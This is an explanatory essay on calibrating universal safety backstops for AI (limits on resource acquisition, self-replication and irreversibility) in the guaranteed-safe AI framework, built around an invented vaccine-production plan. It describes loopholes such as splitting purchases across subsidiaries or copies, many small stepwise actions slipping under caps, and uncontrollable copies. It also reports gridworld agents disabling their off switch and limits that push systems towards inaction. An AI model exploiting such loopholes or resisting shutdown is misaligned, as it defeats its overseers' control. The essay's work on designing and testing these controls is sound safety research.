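# Calibrating Universal Safety Backstops for AI: Strictness Against Usefulness

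## What a universal safety backstop is and how it can be wrong

A universal safety backstop is a limit that every plan an AI system makes must satisfy, whatever the task. It might cap the share of a scarce resource the system buys, the number of copies of itself it runs, or the amount of change it causes that people could not undo. The idea comes from research on AI with mathematical safety guarantees, where a system may carry out a plan only after a separate check has shown that serious harm is improbable. Whoever sets a backstop must decide how strict to make it. It can wrongly allow dangerous plans if it is too loose or block useful ones if it is too strict, and a badly designed backstop can do both.

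### The guaranteed-safe framework

In most AI safety work, developers test a system on many inputs and correct any bad behaviour they find. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding plan for a programme at the British research agency ARIA, objected that a clean test result gives very little confidence about inputs outside the test. Dalrymple wanted a bound on the probability of unsafe outcomes that holds across every plausible starting condition. Engineers in older fields already work this way. Nora Ammann, who now directs the ARIA programme, gave the example of bridges in *Guaranteed Safe AI*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. In the 1870s about a quarter of bridges collapsed within ten years, whereas a modern engineer can put the chance of collapse over a decade below one in a million. That bound holds only if nobody exceeds a stated load.

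*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes three components that together could yield statements of this kind about AI. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. It is separate from any picture of the world inside the AI, and ideally people can read and debate it. The safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. It can simply rule something out, without ranking outcomes from better to worse as the reward function that trains an AI does. The verifier proves, or at least bounds, how well a plan meets the specification, relative to the world model.

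Suppose the AI proposes a plan π. The world model gives the range of things that could follow, and the specification marks which of them count as violations. The verifier then computes a number u(π) that the probability of a violation cannot exceed if the world model is right. The plan goes ahead only if

u(π) ≤ ε,

where ε is the risk threshold, the highest probability of violation at which a plan may still proceed. The test uses the bound and not the probability itself, which nobody knows. If the true chance of a violation is one in ten million, but the verifier can establish only that it is below one in a thousand, then the plan fails a threshold of one in a million. Nothing is wrong with the plan in that case. The proof was too weak.

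*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply to sceptics by one of the framework's co-authors, describes proofs of different strengths. It starts with a proof that something never happens, such as two subsystems running at the same time. A weaker kind shows that a probability stays below some figure. An even weaker kind shows that an estimate approaches the right answer as the computation runs longer, but the estimate may be well off when someone has to act on it.

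For general-purpose AI, all this is still largely a research plan. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) is a survey of research priorities that drew on more than 100 conference participants. It concluded that methods at the time could not support strong assurances about how the most advanced systems behave. The ARIA programme originally sought agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", ARIA's word for the checking system. By May 2026, Ammann thought timely international agreement on this was less likely and had moved the programme towards mathematical tools and cybersecurity (*Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the plan).

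### Backstops and deployment-specific properties

A power company that hands part of its grid to an AI will want the grid's frequency to stay within certain bounds. This is a deployment-specific property, a safety requirement for one use. Engineers who know the grid can write it precisely, and they need only a model of the grid to check it. Ben Goldhaber, another co-author, used power infrastructure on The Cognitive Revolution to illustrate what the finished product might look like: a one-in-a-million chance that the AI's plan leaves the agreed tolerances.

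Universal safety backstops are limits that don't mention any task. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives several examples, including that the system should not copy itself to external computers, modify its own source code or communicate outside certain channels. Policy proposals for behavioural "red lines" are similar. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025) treats them as boundaries that AI systems must not cross. But a red line usually forbids a kind of act outright, while a backstop may restrict something that useful plans also involve, such as buying supplies. In that case, somebody has to choose a numerical limit.

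A backstop and a specific requirement are both useful because each can catch harms that the other misses. At a forum in Hong Kong, the computer scientist Stuart Russell said that general-purpose AI can go wrong in so many ways that nobody can easily write down what being safe means (Gu, 2025). People can still write down some things they definitely do not want, and Russell's first example was replication without permission. In the grid example, an AI could hold the frequency perfectly steady while it bought up a continent's spare transformers or installed itself on the computers of neighbouring utilities. No engineer drafting a frequency requirement would think to forbid these things. A backstop on acquisition or replication forbids them because it restricts means that many different harms have in common, so nobody has to foresee the particular harm. But a two-hour blackout may involve no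 purchases, no copies and little that is permanent, so a backstop could miss it entirely, while the frequency requirement would catch it.

This is a good argument for combining a backstop with a task's own requirements, but the combination is still incomplete. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues from information theory that any specification of an ambiguous outside concept such as "harm" must leave something out. That supports adding a backstop, but the backstop is also a specification, so it must leave something out too. Combining them means only that a harm has to get past two sets of requirements, drafted on different principles.

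Universality also places greater demands on the world model. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends the framework for domains with solid science and little chaos, such as electrical grids and supply chains, but not for chatbots. A frequency requirement can apply within one such domain, but a limit on irreversible effects must cover effects that may occur anywhere. The world model therefore has to include those effects wherever they occur or allow for what it leaves out.

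### An invented example: emergency vaccine production

The following case and its figures are invented. The case is close to what researchers have in mind, since Ammann lists vaccine and drug supply chains among the possible applications of the ARIA tools.

An epidemic has begun, and a health ministry asks an AI to plan emergency vaccine production. The AI's plan has three features that matter:

- it buys 40% of the available supply of a scarce filter that vaccine makers need;
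- it runs 200 copies of the AI to schedule the work of factories and suppliers;
- it commits production to one strain of the virus.

Assume that the plan meets every deployment-specific property: the batches will be sterile, the doses potent, the cold storage adequate. A backstop could still stop it on any of the three features, because the purchase is resource acquisition, the copies are self-replication, and the commitment may be hard to reverse once the factories have converted their lines. (How to measure irreversibility is a separate problem.)

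The three facts do not settle whether the plan is good. The other users of the filter may have a year's stock, the copies may shut down when the schedule is complete, and the strain may be the right one. Or the purchase may halt production of another essential medicine, the copies may keep running on unmonitored machines, and the vaccine may not work against the strain that spreads. A limit based only on "40%", "200" and "one strain" gives the same result in both cases.

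### Why a conservative limit rejects safe plans

Nobody can write down a condition that is true of exactly the safe plans. The framework's answer is a conservative safety predicate. A predicate is a condition that a plan either meets or fails, and a conservative one is sufficient for safety without being necessary for it. If C is the predicate, then

C(π) implies that π is safe, but some safe plans do not satisfy C.

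False alarms follow from the definition. The verifier approves only plans that satisfy C, so it rejects any safe plan that doesn't, and by hypothesis some safe plans don't. Changing the predicate is the only way to get those plans approved, since better proofs or faster computers would not make them satisfy C.

Predicting how ill a virus would make a given person would take impossible amounts of data. According to *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a modeller who wants to guarantee that the virus cannot infect people at all "only" has to pair each protein it codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells and check whether the pair could let the virus in. If no pair could, the virus is harmless to humans. The paper acknowledges that this test would also rule out some helpful gene therapies. It proposes adding a second stage, in which researchers look for an antibody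 against each suspect fragment and refuse synthesis only where none will work. This would allow some of the useful sequences but require much more science.

The same thing can happen with a cap on purchases. Suppose no plan can cause a dangerous shortage if it buys less than 10% of any critical medical supply. A 10% cap is then a conservative limit for preventing such shortages, and it is easy to check. But it rejects the vaccine plan even when everyone else has a year's stock of filters.

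Proponents of conservative limits hope that they will sacrifice little usefulness. The essay *Safety First* discusses the "deontic sufficiency hypothesis", the idea that people can specify the avoidance of catastrophe separately from, and more easily than, everything else they want from AI. A commenter in the online discussion of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* was unpersuaded, and asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas without driving them insane. The same commenter doubted that reducing any simple quantity necessarily makes an AI safer. Reducing some simple quantities to an extreme degree might guarantee safety, but the commenter expected that the system would then do nothing useful.

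The central dispute about backstops is whether a limit can be tight enough to be sufficient and still loose enough to allow good plans. The answer may well differ for copying and for irreversibility. A defender of the framework conceded in the same discussion that the approach is most likely to fail by producing an AI that does nothing. The defender's counterexample was a fleet of robots that install solar panels without damaging animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that speak to people only from a tightly structured script. That task is ambitious and valuable, and people can probably specify it without paralysing the system, but it is much tidier than dealing with an epidemic.

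The mathematics shows why a safety backstop can so easily favor inaction. One of Dalrymple's example specifications limits the probability that a person comes to harm when the AI acts but would not have come to harm had it done nothing. Doing nothing is the baseline for measuring a plan's effects. If the plan is itself to do nothing, this probability is zero, because a person would have to both come to harm and not come to harm under the same course of events. Inaction therefore passes at any threshold, however strict, even during an epidemic.

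### The two kinds of error

A universal safety backstop can err by blocking a plan that is safe and beneficial (a false rejection) or by approving one that is catastrophic (a missed danger).

| | Plan is in fact safe and beneficial | Plan is in fact catastrophic |
|---|---|---|
| **Backstop approves** | Correct approval | Missed danger |
| **Backstop rejects** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

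Blocking the vaccine plan is a false rejection if there are enough filters and the right strain. If the medicine is halted and the copies are unwatched, approving the plan is a missed danger, provided the consequences are bad enough to count as a catastrophe. Many plans fit neither category. Blocking a harmless but useless plan loses almost nothing, and plans that are bad but not catastrophic are mostly left to deployment-specific properties.

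A conservative limit keeps missed dangers within the small probability that the risk threshold tolerates if its predicate is sufficient and its world model is accurate. Both are claims that people make about the limit, and either can be false. If the 10% cap is applied to each buyer separately, it will allow a plan that buys 8% of the filters through each of five subsidiaries, which acquires the same 40% in total. A world model that leaves out the other medicine will predict no shortage. Designers can add a margin, meaning extra strictness to allow for errors in the model, but a margin on the wrong quantity does little for safety and still rules out good plans, so a backstop can be both too strict and too loose.

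### Adding limits only shrinks what passes

Backstops tend to accumulate. Let A be the set of plans that satisfy the existing limits, and let B be the set that satisfies a new one. If a plan must satisfy every limit, the approved set becomes A ∩ B, which contains only plans that were already in A. So as long as the old limits, the world model and the threshold stay the same, adding a limit can't increase missed dangers or reduce false rejections.

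Reviewers have to judge backstops as a set, because together they can reject far more good plans than any one of them does alone. Suppose there are ten backstops, and each wrongly rejects 5% of good plans, a rate most people might think tolerable. Together they reject 5% of good plans if they all reject the same ones, and 50% if no two reject the same plan. If the rejections are statistically independent, 0.95^10, or about 60%, of good plans survive, so the backstops together reject about 40%.

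Neither adding a cap nor tightening one can reduce both errors at once, but replacing a poor measure with a better one sometimes can. For example, a limit on the shortage that a purchase leaves for everyone else would allow the vaccine plan when stocks are ample and block it when they are not. Splitting the order among five subsidiaries would not change the result.

Calibration therefore starts with deciding what to measure, then how much usefulness the limits must leave, what risk to accept and what margin to add for an imperfect world model. The next step is to test the limits for both kinds of error and adjust them based on the results. If the limits still reject good plans, changing the plan or strengthening the evidence for it is worth trying before loosening the limit.

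## Turning each limit into something measurable

A rule that an AI must never do anything irreversible would forbid vaccination, because an injection can't be undone. A rule against acquiring resources would stop the AI from ordering gloves for a hospital, and a rule against copying itself would stop the nightly backup. Each rule addresses a real danger but forbids something that ordinary plans also involve. Whoever sets a backstop needs quantities that are large for dangerous plans and small for routine work, and that the verifier can bound using the world model.

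### Irreversibility

Taken literally, the word covers everything. Armstrong and Levinstein pointed out in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) that any action, or failure to act, permanently changes the future, even if only a little. Some of these changes hardly matter, such as the US president's atoms ending up slightly to the left of where they would have been. Armstrong and Levinstein wanted a "low-impact" AI that could pursue even a badly chosen goal without changing much else, so they needed a way to ignore such changes.

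One of their proposals is to describe the world coarsely, with a very long list of varied quantities. Their examples include the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is one complete set of values for the list, the AI's impact is

max over V of |P(V | AI on) − P(V | AI never on)|,

the largest gap between the probability of any set of values with the AI and without it. The president's atoms drop out because nothing on the list records them. The quantities need not matter in themselves. The hope is that an AI could not gain much power without disturbing some of them.

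The largest gap can be tiny even when the AI has shifted nearly everything, because with a billion quantities, any exact combination of values is extremely improbable whether the AI is on or off. Adding up the gaps would avoid this. A worse problem for vaccine production is that ending an epidemic would also change a great many items on the list. Armstrong and Levinstein discuss exempting the desired effect, for instance by leaving the AI's message to its users out of the comparison, but then nothing limits the message's effects.

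In *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, Shu and Wei (2026) define an irreversible decision more practically, as one with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. For the vaccine plan, an official could estimate the weeks and money needed to convert the factories to another strain. The definition works less well for patients, because no amount of money can reverse an injection, even though hardly anyone would want it reversed. The relevant cost must be the cost of restoring something people would want back, and somebody has to specify what that is.

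Another approach counts the options that an action closes off. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which an AI "agent" learns from rewards. Older methods checked only whether the agent could still return to where it started, so breaking one vase cost as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed a graded measure. It begins with how easily the agent can get from a state x to a state y:

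R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γ^N].

A policy is a way of choosing actions, N is the number of steps the journey takes, E is the average over chance, and γ is a discount factor, here a little below 1. The state the agent is already in scores 1, and a state it can never reach scores 0. Relative reachability compares the present state s with a baseline state s′ and averages the losses over the set S of all states in the model:

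d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) Σ over y in S of max(R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0).

Suppose the world model distinguishes ten mixes of vaccine that the factories could make, and all ten score 1 if the AI does nothing. Committing to one strain puts five of them eight weeks away. With γ at 0.99 per week, those five each fall to 0.99^8, or about 0.92, and the average loss over all ten is about 0.04. If converting the factories would instead ruin the lines for other strains, the five fall to 0 and the average loss is 0.5. The second loss is more than ten times the first, even though "commits to one strain" describes both plans.

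The figure depends on how the model divides the world into states. Adding ninety states that neither plan affects would cut both losses to a tenth without making either plan safer. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value being able to reach them. That would help, but it would require specifying some human values after all.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, extended the idea from reaching states to achieving goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a list of auxiliary goals alongside its real task. The agent doesn't have to achieve them, but it pays for changing its ability to do so:

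Penalty(s, a) = Σ from i = 1 to n of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, a₀)|.

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, a₀ is the action of doing nothing, and n is the number of auxiliary goals. Q_i(s, a) is the total reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued goal i as well as possible, with later reward counting for less. The vertical bars make each change positive, whether the agent's ability to achieve the goal rises or falls.

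Take an action that buys the filters and converts the factories to one strain, with two auxiliary goals and invented values:

| Auxiliary goal | Q_i if the AI does nothing | Q_i if it acts | Absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the other medicine that needs the filter | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| Make a vaccine against a second strain | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The penalty is 3 + 5 = 8. Turner and colleagues divide it by a scale, such as the agent's total ability if it does nothing (here 16), so that the units of reward do not matter. The agent multiplies the result, 0.5, by a weight that the designer tunes, then subtracts the product from its reward for the task.

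Relative reachability would not have counted the rise from 6 to 9. Turner and colleagues count gains because an agent that stays on can do more towards almost any goal, and a measure of losses alone would not penalize it for resisting shutdown. In one test by Krakovna and colleagues, with inaction from the start as the baseline, agents penalized only for losses disabled their off switch, while agents also penalized for gains left it alone. But penalizing gains also discourages improvements that people want.

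*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) observes that the penalty protects only the agent's own options, a gap that matters a good deal for backstops. Often this makes little difference, because a vase that the AI breaks is broken for everyone. But a purchase moves options from other people to the AI. In the table, the AI becomes better at making the other medicine because it now holds the filters, and the firm that used to make the medicine may have to stop. The penalty records the AI's gain of 3, and would do the same if the AI had found the filters unclaimed in a warehouse. Detecting the difference would require a second set of Q values that measures what other people can still achieve.

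The early evidence for both measures comes from gridworlds, toy environments of a few squares. In one, the agent has to push a box out of its way. Agents under the older yes-or-no measure took the short route and jammed the box in a corner, while agents under relative reachability or attainable utility took the longer, safer route. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five randomly generated auxiliary goals could produce careful behaviour. But exact relative reachability compares every pair of states, which is infeasible in environments much bigger than a gridworld. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) still described impact measures as usable only in fairly simple environments, because they require the agent to observe the state of the world.

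*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the formula but replacing each Q_i with a score from an "overseer". An overseer can be a smaller language model or a simple safety check, and a₀ can be any cautious default, such as deferring to a person. On a modified version of SWE-bench, a test of software repair, weaker overseers constrained a stronger model that was working against them. This makes the penalty computable for modern systems, but it now measures how differently the overseers rate an action and the default. Unless their scores track lost options, the penalty is a poor measure of irreversibility. Because the formula takes an absolute value, the penalty also rises when an overseer rates an action much *better* than the default.

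An agent will accept any of these penalties if the reward is high enough, so a backstop needs a cap. Krakovna and colleagues preferred penalties because a rule that the starting state must stay reachable would forbid even irreversible actions that people want, such as making an omelette. That objection is strongest against yes-or-no measures, since a cap on a graded measure can allow small irreversible changes. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) note in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that a penalty's weight can correspond to an implied constraint, so work on penalties can inform work on caps, and vice versa.

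### The choice of baseline

Relative reachability needs a baseline state s′, and attainable utility needs a definition of "doing nothing" for comparison. These choices can change whether a plan is judged acceptable.

The simplest baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the AI began. It fails when the world changes by itself. Krakovna and colleagues built a toy sushi restaurant in which a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so agents using relative reachability or attainable utility with this baseline took the dish off the belt, even though they could have reached their goal just as quickly without touching it. During an epidemic, this baseline would penalize the vaccine plan for deaths and factory closures the plan didn't cause, and reward the AI for interfering to prevent any change.

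Inaction from the start is the course of events in which the AI never does anything. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. This baseline can fail when the agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase breaks in the do-nothing world, so an intact vase is a deviation, and the agent keeps incurring a penalty for it. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A patient saved by a vaccine is the same kind of deviation.

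Turner and colleagues introduced a baseline that avoids this, inaction from the present step. It compares each action with doing nothing at that moment, given everything the agent has already done, so the agent is penalized once for lifting the vase and gains nothing by putting it back. The comparison has to include later effects, because a vase just placed on a moving belt has not yet broken. A version that compared single steps failed the off-switch test because most of the effect of disabling the switch came later.

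This baseline fails when stopping is itself dangerous. An AI driving along a winding road would crash if it did nothing for a moment, so, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Similarly, if an AI runs vaccine fermenters and one missed step would spoil the batch, wasting half of it looks harmless by comparison. Some researchers still prefer the stepwise version. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025), for example, uses it and penalises only changes for the worse.

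The stepwise baseline also lets an agent get around a cap through many small actions. Suppose no single action may take more than 1% of the filters. Forty purchases of 1% each will pass, because each is compared with a world in which the earlier purchases have already happened. Comparing with a world in which the agent had done nothing from the start gives the full 40%.

So different limits may need different baselines. Lindner and colleagues separate the two kinds of undoing with an example in which an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door behind it. Closing the door is good because opening it was only a means to the task, whereas putting the rescued vase back on the belt is bad because the vase's survival was the point of the task. Selling unused filters and shutting down surplus copies are like closing the door,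 so inaction from the start is a sensible baseline for acquisition and replication, but a poor one for the patients. Lindner and colleagues regarded finding a single baseline that handles both kinds of case as an unsolved problem.

Chaos is a problem for all of these baselines. In an example from Armstrong and Levinstein, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter on the day of a very close election, and the voter picks Alice over Bob partly because of the apricots. The breakfast changed the government, but nobody could have predicted that, and many other small things could have had the same effect. Armstrong and Levinstein would therefore compare the probabilities of outcomes, averaged over everything unpredictable, rather than compare one course of events with another. Otherwise almost any action in a chaotic world appears to have an enormous impact, and a strict limit leaves the AI doing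 nothing.

### ARIA's do-nothing counterfactual

Dalrymple's specification that compares acting with doing nothing appears in full in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024), the first version of the plan. It puts harm to people in place of lost options. Lightly rewritten, it reads

The probability that at least one person comes to harm if the AI acts, but would not if it did nothing, must be less than 1 in 10,000.

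The symbol ω stands for everything unknown, such as how the virus will mutate. For each ω, the world model runs twice, once with the AI in control and once with nothing in its place. The specification fails on that ω if anyone at all comes to harm in the first run but not in the second. The probability of drawing such an ω must stay below one in ten thousand. (Whether that is the right number is a separate matter.)

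The comparison sensibly excludes harm that would have happened anyway, but it measures only the probability of at least one new victim. Suppose ten million people receive the vaccine and it causes a serious reaction in one in a million, so ten reactions are expected. If one in ten of those people would have fallen seriously ill without the vaccine, the expected number of new victims is nine. If the reactions are independent, the chance of no new victim is e⁻⁹, or about one in 8,000. The plan therefore has about a 99.99% chance of harming someone new, while the specification allows 0.01%. The result is the same if the vaccine also saves 50,000 lives, because the formula doesn't count people who come to harm only when the AI does nothing.

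Chaos makes this worse. If the AI schedules a few thousand lorries, it changes which cars are at which junctions, and over a year different people will have accidents. Even if there are fewer accidents overall, somebody will probably be hurt who would otherwise have been fine. The formula would rule out nearly any large plan if it were applied to a whole country.

The formula can also miss danger. "Harmed" is a yes-or-no label here, so if it covers any serious illness, a faulty vaccine that kills people who would have been seriously ill anyway adds no new victims. The formula also doesn't distinguish one victim from a million, except through its probability.

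None of this is a strong objection to the formula's original use, to illustrate what a specification language should be able to express. The formula could work well for a medical device with one patient. For a universal backstop, the obvious repair is to count a run as a failure only if it has more than some number of new victims. Comparing total harm in the two runs would also give credit for lives saved, but it would approve a plan that kills 1,000 people to save 2,000 others, which many people would refuse. In a revised version of the thesis, Dalrymple points towards grading the severity of harm, referring readers to work by Halpern and colleagues on quantifying it. In the second version of the plan, from May 2026, Ammann still gives a bound on harm relative to doing nothing as an example.

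Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, address severity directly. They agree that the value of the world with no AI deployed marks the line between benefit and harm. But a robot knocking over a vase is an outcome below that line, and nobody would call it a catastrophe. So they add a second, much lower reference point, "orthogonal value", which is the value of a very simple course of events unrelated to what people want, such as the world's contents in a random arrangement. The further an outcome falls from the no-AI value towards orthogonal value, the more it undoes what people have built up, and the more catastrophic it is. On this scale, ten vaccine reactions would be a tiny fall, while the permanent loss of a country's drug industry would be a considerable one. This is the right distinction for a backstop against catastrophe, but it is difficult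 to compute because both reference points depend on a full account of human preferences, and backstops are attractive largely because they are meant to work without one.

### Resource acquisition

Every business buys inputs, so a limit on acquisition has to say how much is too much, and of what.

An absolute cap, such as 10,000 filters, is the easiest limit to check but the quickest to go out of date. Ten thousand filters is a small order if manufacturers make a million a month, but if only 12,000 exist, it leaves 2,000 for everyone else. A cap set as a share of supply adjusts for this, but someone has to choose the denominator. An order for 40% of the filters on sale this month may be little more than 3% of a year's output. If the rule doesn't specify the denominator, the planner can choose one that keeps the order under the cap.

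Even a well-defined share doesn't account for how much other people need. A better measure divides the supply left after the purchase by what other users need over the same period. If the AI buys 40 of 100 filters and the others need 30, the ratio is 60/30, or 2, and there are enough for everyone. If they need 80, the ratio is 0.75 and they are 20 filters short.

Some recent evidence suggests that penalising measured harm to outsiders can reduce that harm with a much smaller loss of cooperation. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) studied language-model agents that could do each other favours, including "trap" favours that could damage an absent team's work. Penalising that damage cut the harm among trap favours by almost half, from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of favours granted fell by about a tenth, from 77.5% to 70.5%. Plenty of harm remained, and it affected software teams rather than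 a medicine supply, but a simple cap on favours would probably have lost more cooperation for the same reduction in harm.

Besides shortages, people fear that an AI will build up power it can use for something else. This can be measured by what the AI still controls once its task is over. Filters used up in vaccine production don't count, but filters in a warehouse under the AI's control, a standing contract for next year's output and a payment account that nobody closed all do, because the AI could use them for other things. A limit on retained control would allow a very large purchase that the task uses up, even if the purchase halted production of another medicine in the meantime, so the ratio is still needed. The limit has no effect on an AI whose task never ends, unless someone sets review dates at which the AI has to give up what it isn't using.

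Shu and Wei draw the line by type of resource. They define critical resources as those whose direct use materially expands an actor's power, such as computing clusters, weapons, energy controls, privileged credentials and capital accounts. They would not let AI directly control any of these. A medical filter probably isn't a critical resource, but the account that pays for it is. The vaccine plan would therefore pass if ministry officials released each payment, but not if the AI held the account. This rule is simple and targets power well, but it would not prevent a shortage of filters caused by purchases that officials had paid for.

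Any cap on a single quantity pushes the plan towards others. Lindner and colleagues imagine a chemical plant whose AI is penalized for the total mass of waste it releases. The AI therefore picks a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen. Similarly, a cap on filters alone could lead the AI to buy up an even scarcer input. The limit should therefore apply to every critical supply the plan affects, with each measured against its own users' needs.

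### Replication

A ban on copying software would rule out backups and any service that runs the same program on several machines to keep up with demand. A limit on the number of copies would allow some of this, but the count can mislead. An idle backup counts the same as a working copy, even one that works a hundred times faster than the others, and a retrained version with a few changes might not count at all. If the limit is 100, an operator could meet it by replacing 200 small copies with 100 large ones that do the same work.

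Total computing power closes that loophole. It measures roughly how much the AI can do at once, and cloud providers already meter it for billing. But it doesn't show where the AI is running. Two hundred copies in the ministry's own data centre may use a thousand times as much computing power as one copy on an unknown server abroad, but only the copy abroad is impossible to stop.

That suggests a third measure, the number of copies the operator can't shut down. It allows the backups and the 200 schedulers, and a cap of zero is reasonable, since few legitimate tasks require a copy that its operator can't stop. It is the best of the three for safety but the hardest to measure, because it requires evidence about machines the operator may not know exist. It also needs a practical definition of being able to shut a copy down. If switching off the schedulers would spoil every batch in the country,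 nobody will dare to do it, even though the operator can. One workable definition is that the operator can stop every copy within a fixed time without causing serious harm, so the measure would also depend on the factories' backup arrangements.

Shu and Wei treat replication as one form of "self-expansion", along with an AI increasing its own permissions, capability or connections. They would cap how fast an AI can gain the authority to do these things without outside approval. This broader scope is useful because an AI may gain more from one administrator's password than from fifty copies of itself. But a cap on the rate alone still lets small permitted increases add up month after month, so the total needs a cap too.

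The essay *low impact* recalls the Sorcerer's Apprentice, whose broomsticks multiply and keep filling a cauldron that is already full, and imagines tiny self-replicating machines that keep replicating after they have painted every car pink. The copies were arguably useful until the job was done, so a replication limit can also include a deadline by which the number of running copies must return to its pre-task level.

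Copies also complicate the limits on acquisition and irreversibility. Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a series of AIs, each with a low impact, may together have a large one. They use this effect deliberately in one example, where two AIs each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid. Each AI counts as low-impact because the laser would miss if the other were off. In the vaccine plan, 200 copies that each buy 0.2% of the filters would get round a cap on shares just as the five subsidiaries did. Both limits therefore have to apply to the copies as a group.

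### The vaccine plan under the better measures

The original description of the plan, "40%, 200 copies and one strain", fitted both a harmless version and a dangerous one. With the invented figures used above and a few more, the measures look like this:

| Measure | Harmless version | Dangerous version |
|---|---|---|
| Share of filters bought | 40% | 40% |
| Filters left, divided by others' needs | 2.0 | 0.75 |
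| Share of filters the AI controls a month after the task | 0% | 15% |
| Copies running at the peak | 200 | 200 |
| Copies the operator cannot shut down | 0 | 12 |
| Relative reachability lost by committing to one strain | 0.04 | 0.5 |

Four of the six measures separate the two versions by a wide margin, but no threshold on the share bought or the count of copies can. Real plans will be harder to classify. One might leave the filter ratio at 0.75 but be otherwise harmless, and the verdict would then depend on whether that shortage would stop an essential medicine or only delay a cosmetic one. If ε is one in ten thousand, ARIA's formula would reject the harmless version as well as the dangerous one, because of the vaccine reactions.

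The better measures also need more information. A purchase order shows how many filters the AI wants, but calculating the ratio requires knowing everyone else's stocks and needs. In the programme that Dalrymple founded, a team led by the start-up HASH has begun collecting this kind of information. It interviewed more than 80 people who work in biopharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. A ministry without such a model could still enforce the 40% figure, but it could not tell which version of the plan it was blocking.

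## Deciding how much usefulness the limits must leave

People can often get around a safety limit by using an AI that doesn't have it. If a health ministry's restricted AI rejects every vaccine plan, the ministry may turn to an unrestricted one, and the backstop then protects nobody. Dalrymple acknowledged in the 2024 thesis that a system's safety does not matter unless the system is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives. A usefulness floor quantifies this requirement as the least value that AI under the limits must deliver for people to choose it over unrestricted AI. Whether any backstop can leave that much value depends on how much it must forbid to keep people safe.

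### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

Dalrymple's bet is that fairly little has to be forbidden. It dates from December 2022, when Dalrymple published it online as davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. "Deontic" means having to do with duties and prohibitions. The hypothesis is that people can find a set of features of the course of events, each of which they understand and a world model can compute, that meets two conditions:

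- if all the features stay near zero, humanity is very probably safe from existential catastrophe;
- keeping them at zero is feasible, with high probability, using technology within reach of known science.

Adding features to the set makes the first condition easier to meet and the second harder. The bet is that some set meets both.

A pandemic or somebody else's hostile AI could raise the features above zero even if the AI did nothing. During an initial period, while the AI builds its infrastructure, the 2022 proposal counts only the effects of the AI's own actions. After that, the AI has to keep the features low whatever the cause. This requirement is more demanding than ARIA's later example specification, which an AI can always satisfy by doing nothing.

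In reply to a reader, davidad added that the constraints should also secure a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. A later remark collected in *Safety First* allows for a few bounded tasks, such as supplying clean water. None of this requires a full account of what people value. *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) reports his analogy that a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their ears by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.

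The analogy works best over a short period. Kolly and Segerie report that Dalrymple was optimistic about finding constraints that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution came along, but they thought relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. This matters because Dalrymple's later estimate of how useful restricted AI must be assumes the restrictions last ten years or more.

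A commenter on *Safety First* thought the hypothesis gave up more usefulness than necessary. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about what people like and dislike. The commenter argued that if developers can control an AI well enough to stop it killing everyone, they can also tell it to avoid anything its language model predicts people would object to. That might well recover some usefulness, but it would not help a verifier much, because people must be able to read and check the verifier's specification. The commenter granted that a compact specification matters to anyone building a mathematical framework.

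### What preserving boundaries would cost

Dalrymple's favourite candidates for the features are boundary violations. A boundary can be defined mathematically using a Markov blanket, a set of variables that separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once you know the state of the blanket, knowing more about the outside doesn't help you predict the inside. A person's blanket is roughly their skin and senses, and a stabbing violates it.

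*«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* (2023) collects Dalrymple's remarks on the idea ("MVP" is business slang for the simplest version of a product that works). Dalrymple commented that it described "my current best hope for deontic sufficiency". In one remark, Dalrymple imagines a "night watchman" AI that scores how far each citizen suffers boundary violations or lacks basic natural resources. The overall score is that of the worst-off citizen, so the AI can't make up for harming one person by helping a million others. But once nobody's boundaries are violated and everyone has the basic resources, the score cannot rise, and nothing in it rewards curing a disease.

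Dalrymple accepted that consequence. In a passage that Kolly and Segerie quote, Dalrymple says that an AI under such limits probably could not ensure that people don't die of cancer. Cancer develops inside the boundary, and reaching in to stop it would conflict with preserving that boundary. The AI could still protect people from violence and pandemics, which come from outside.

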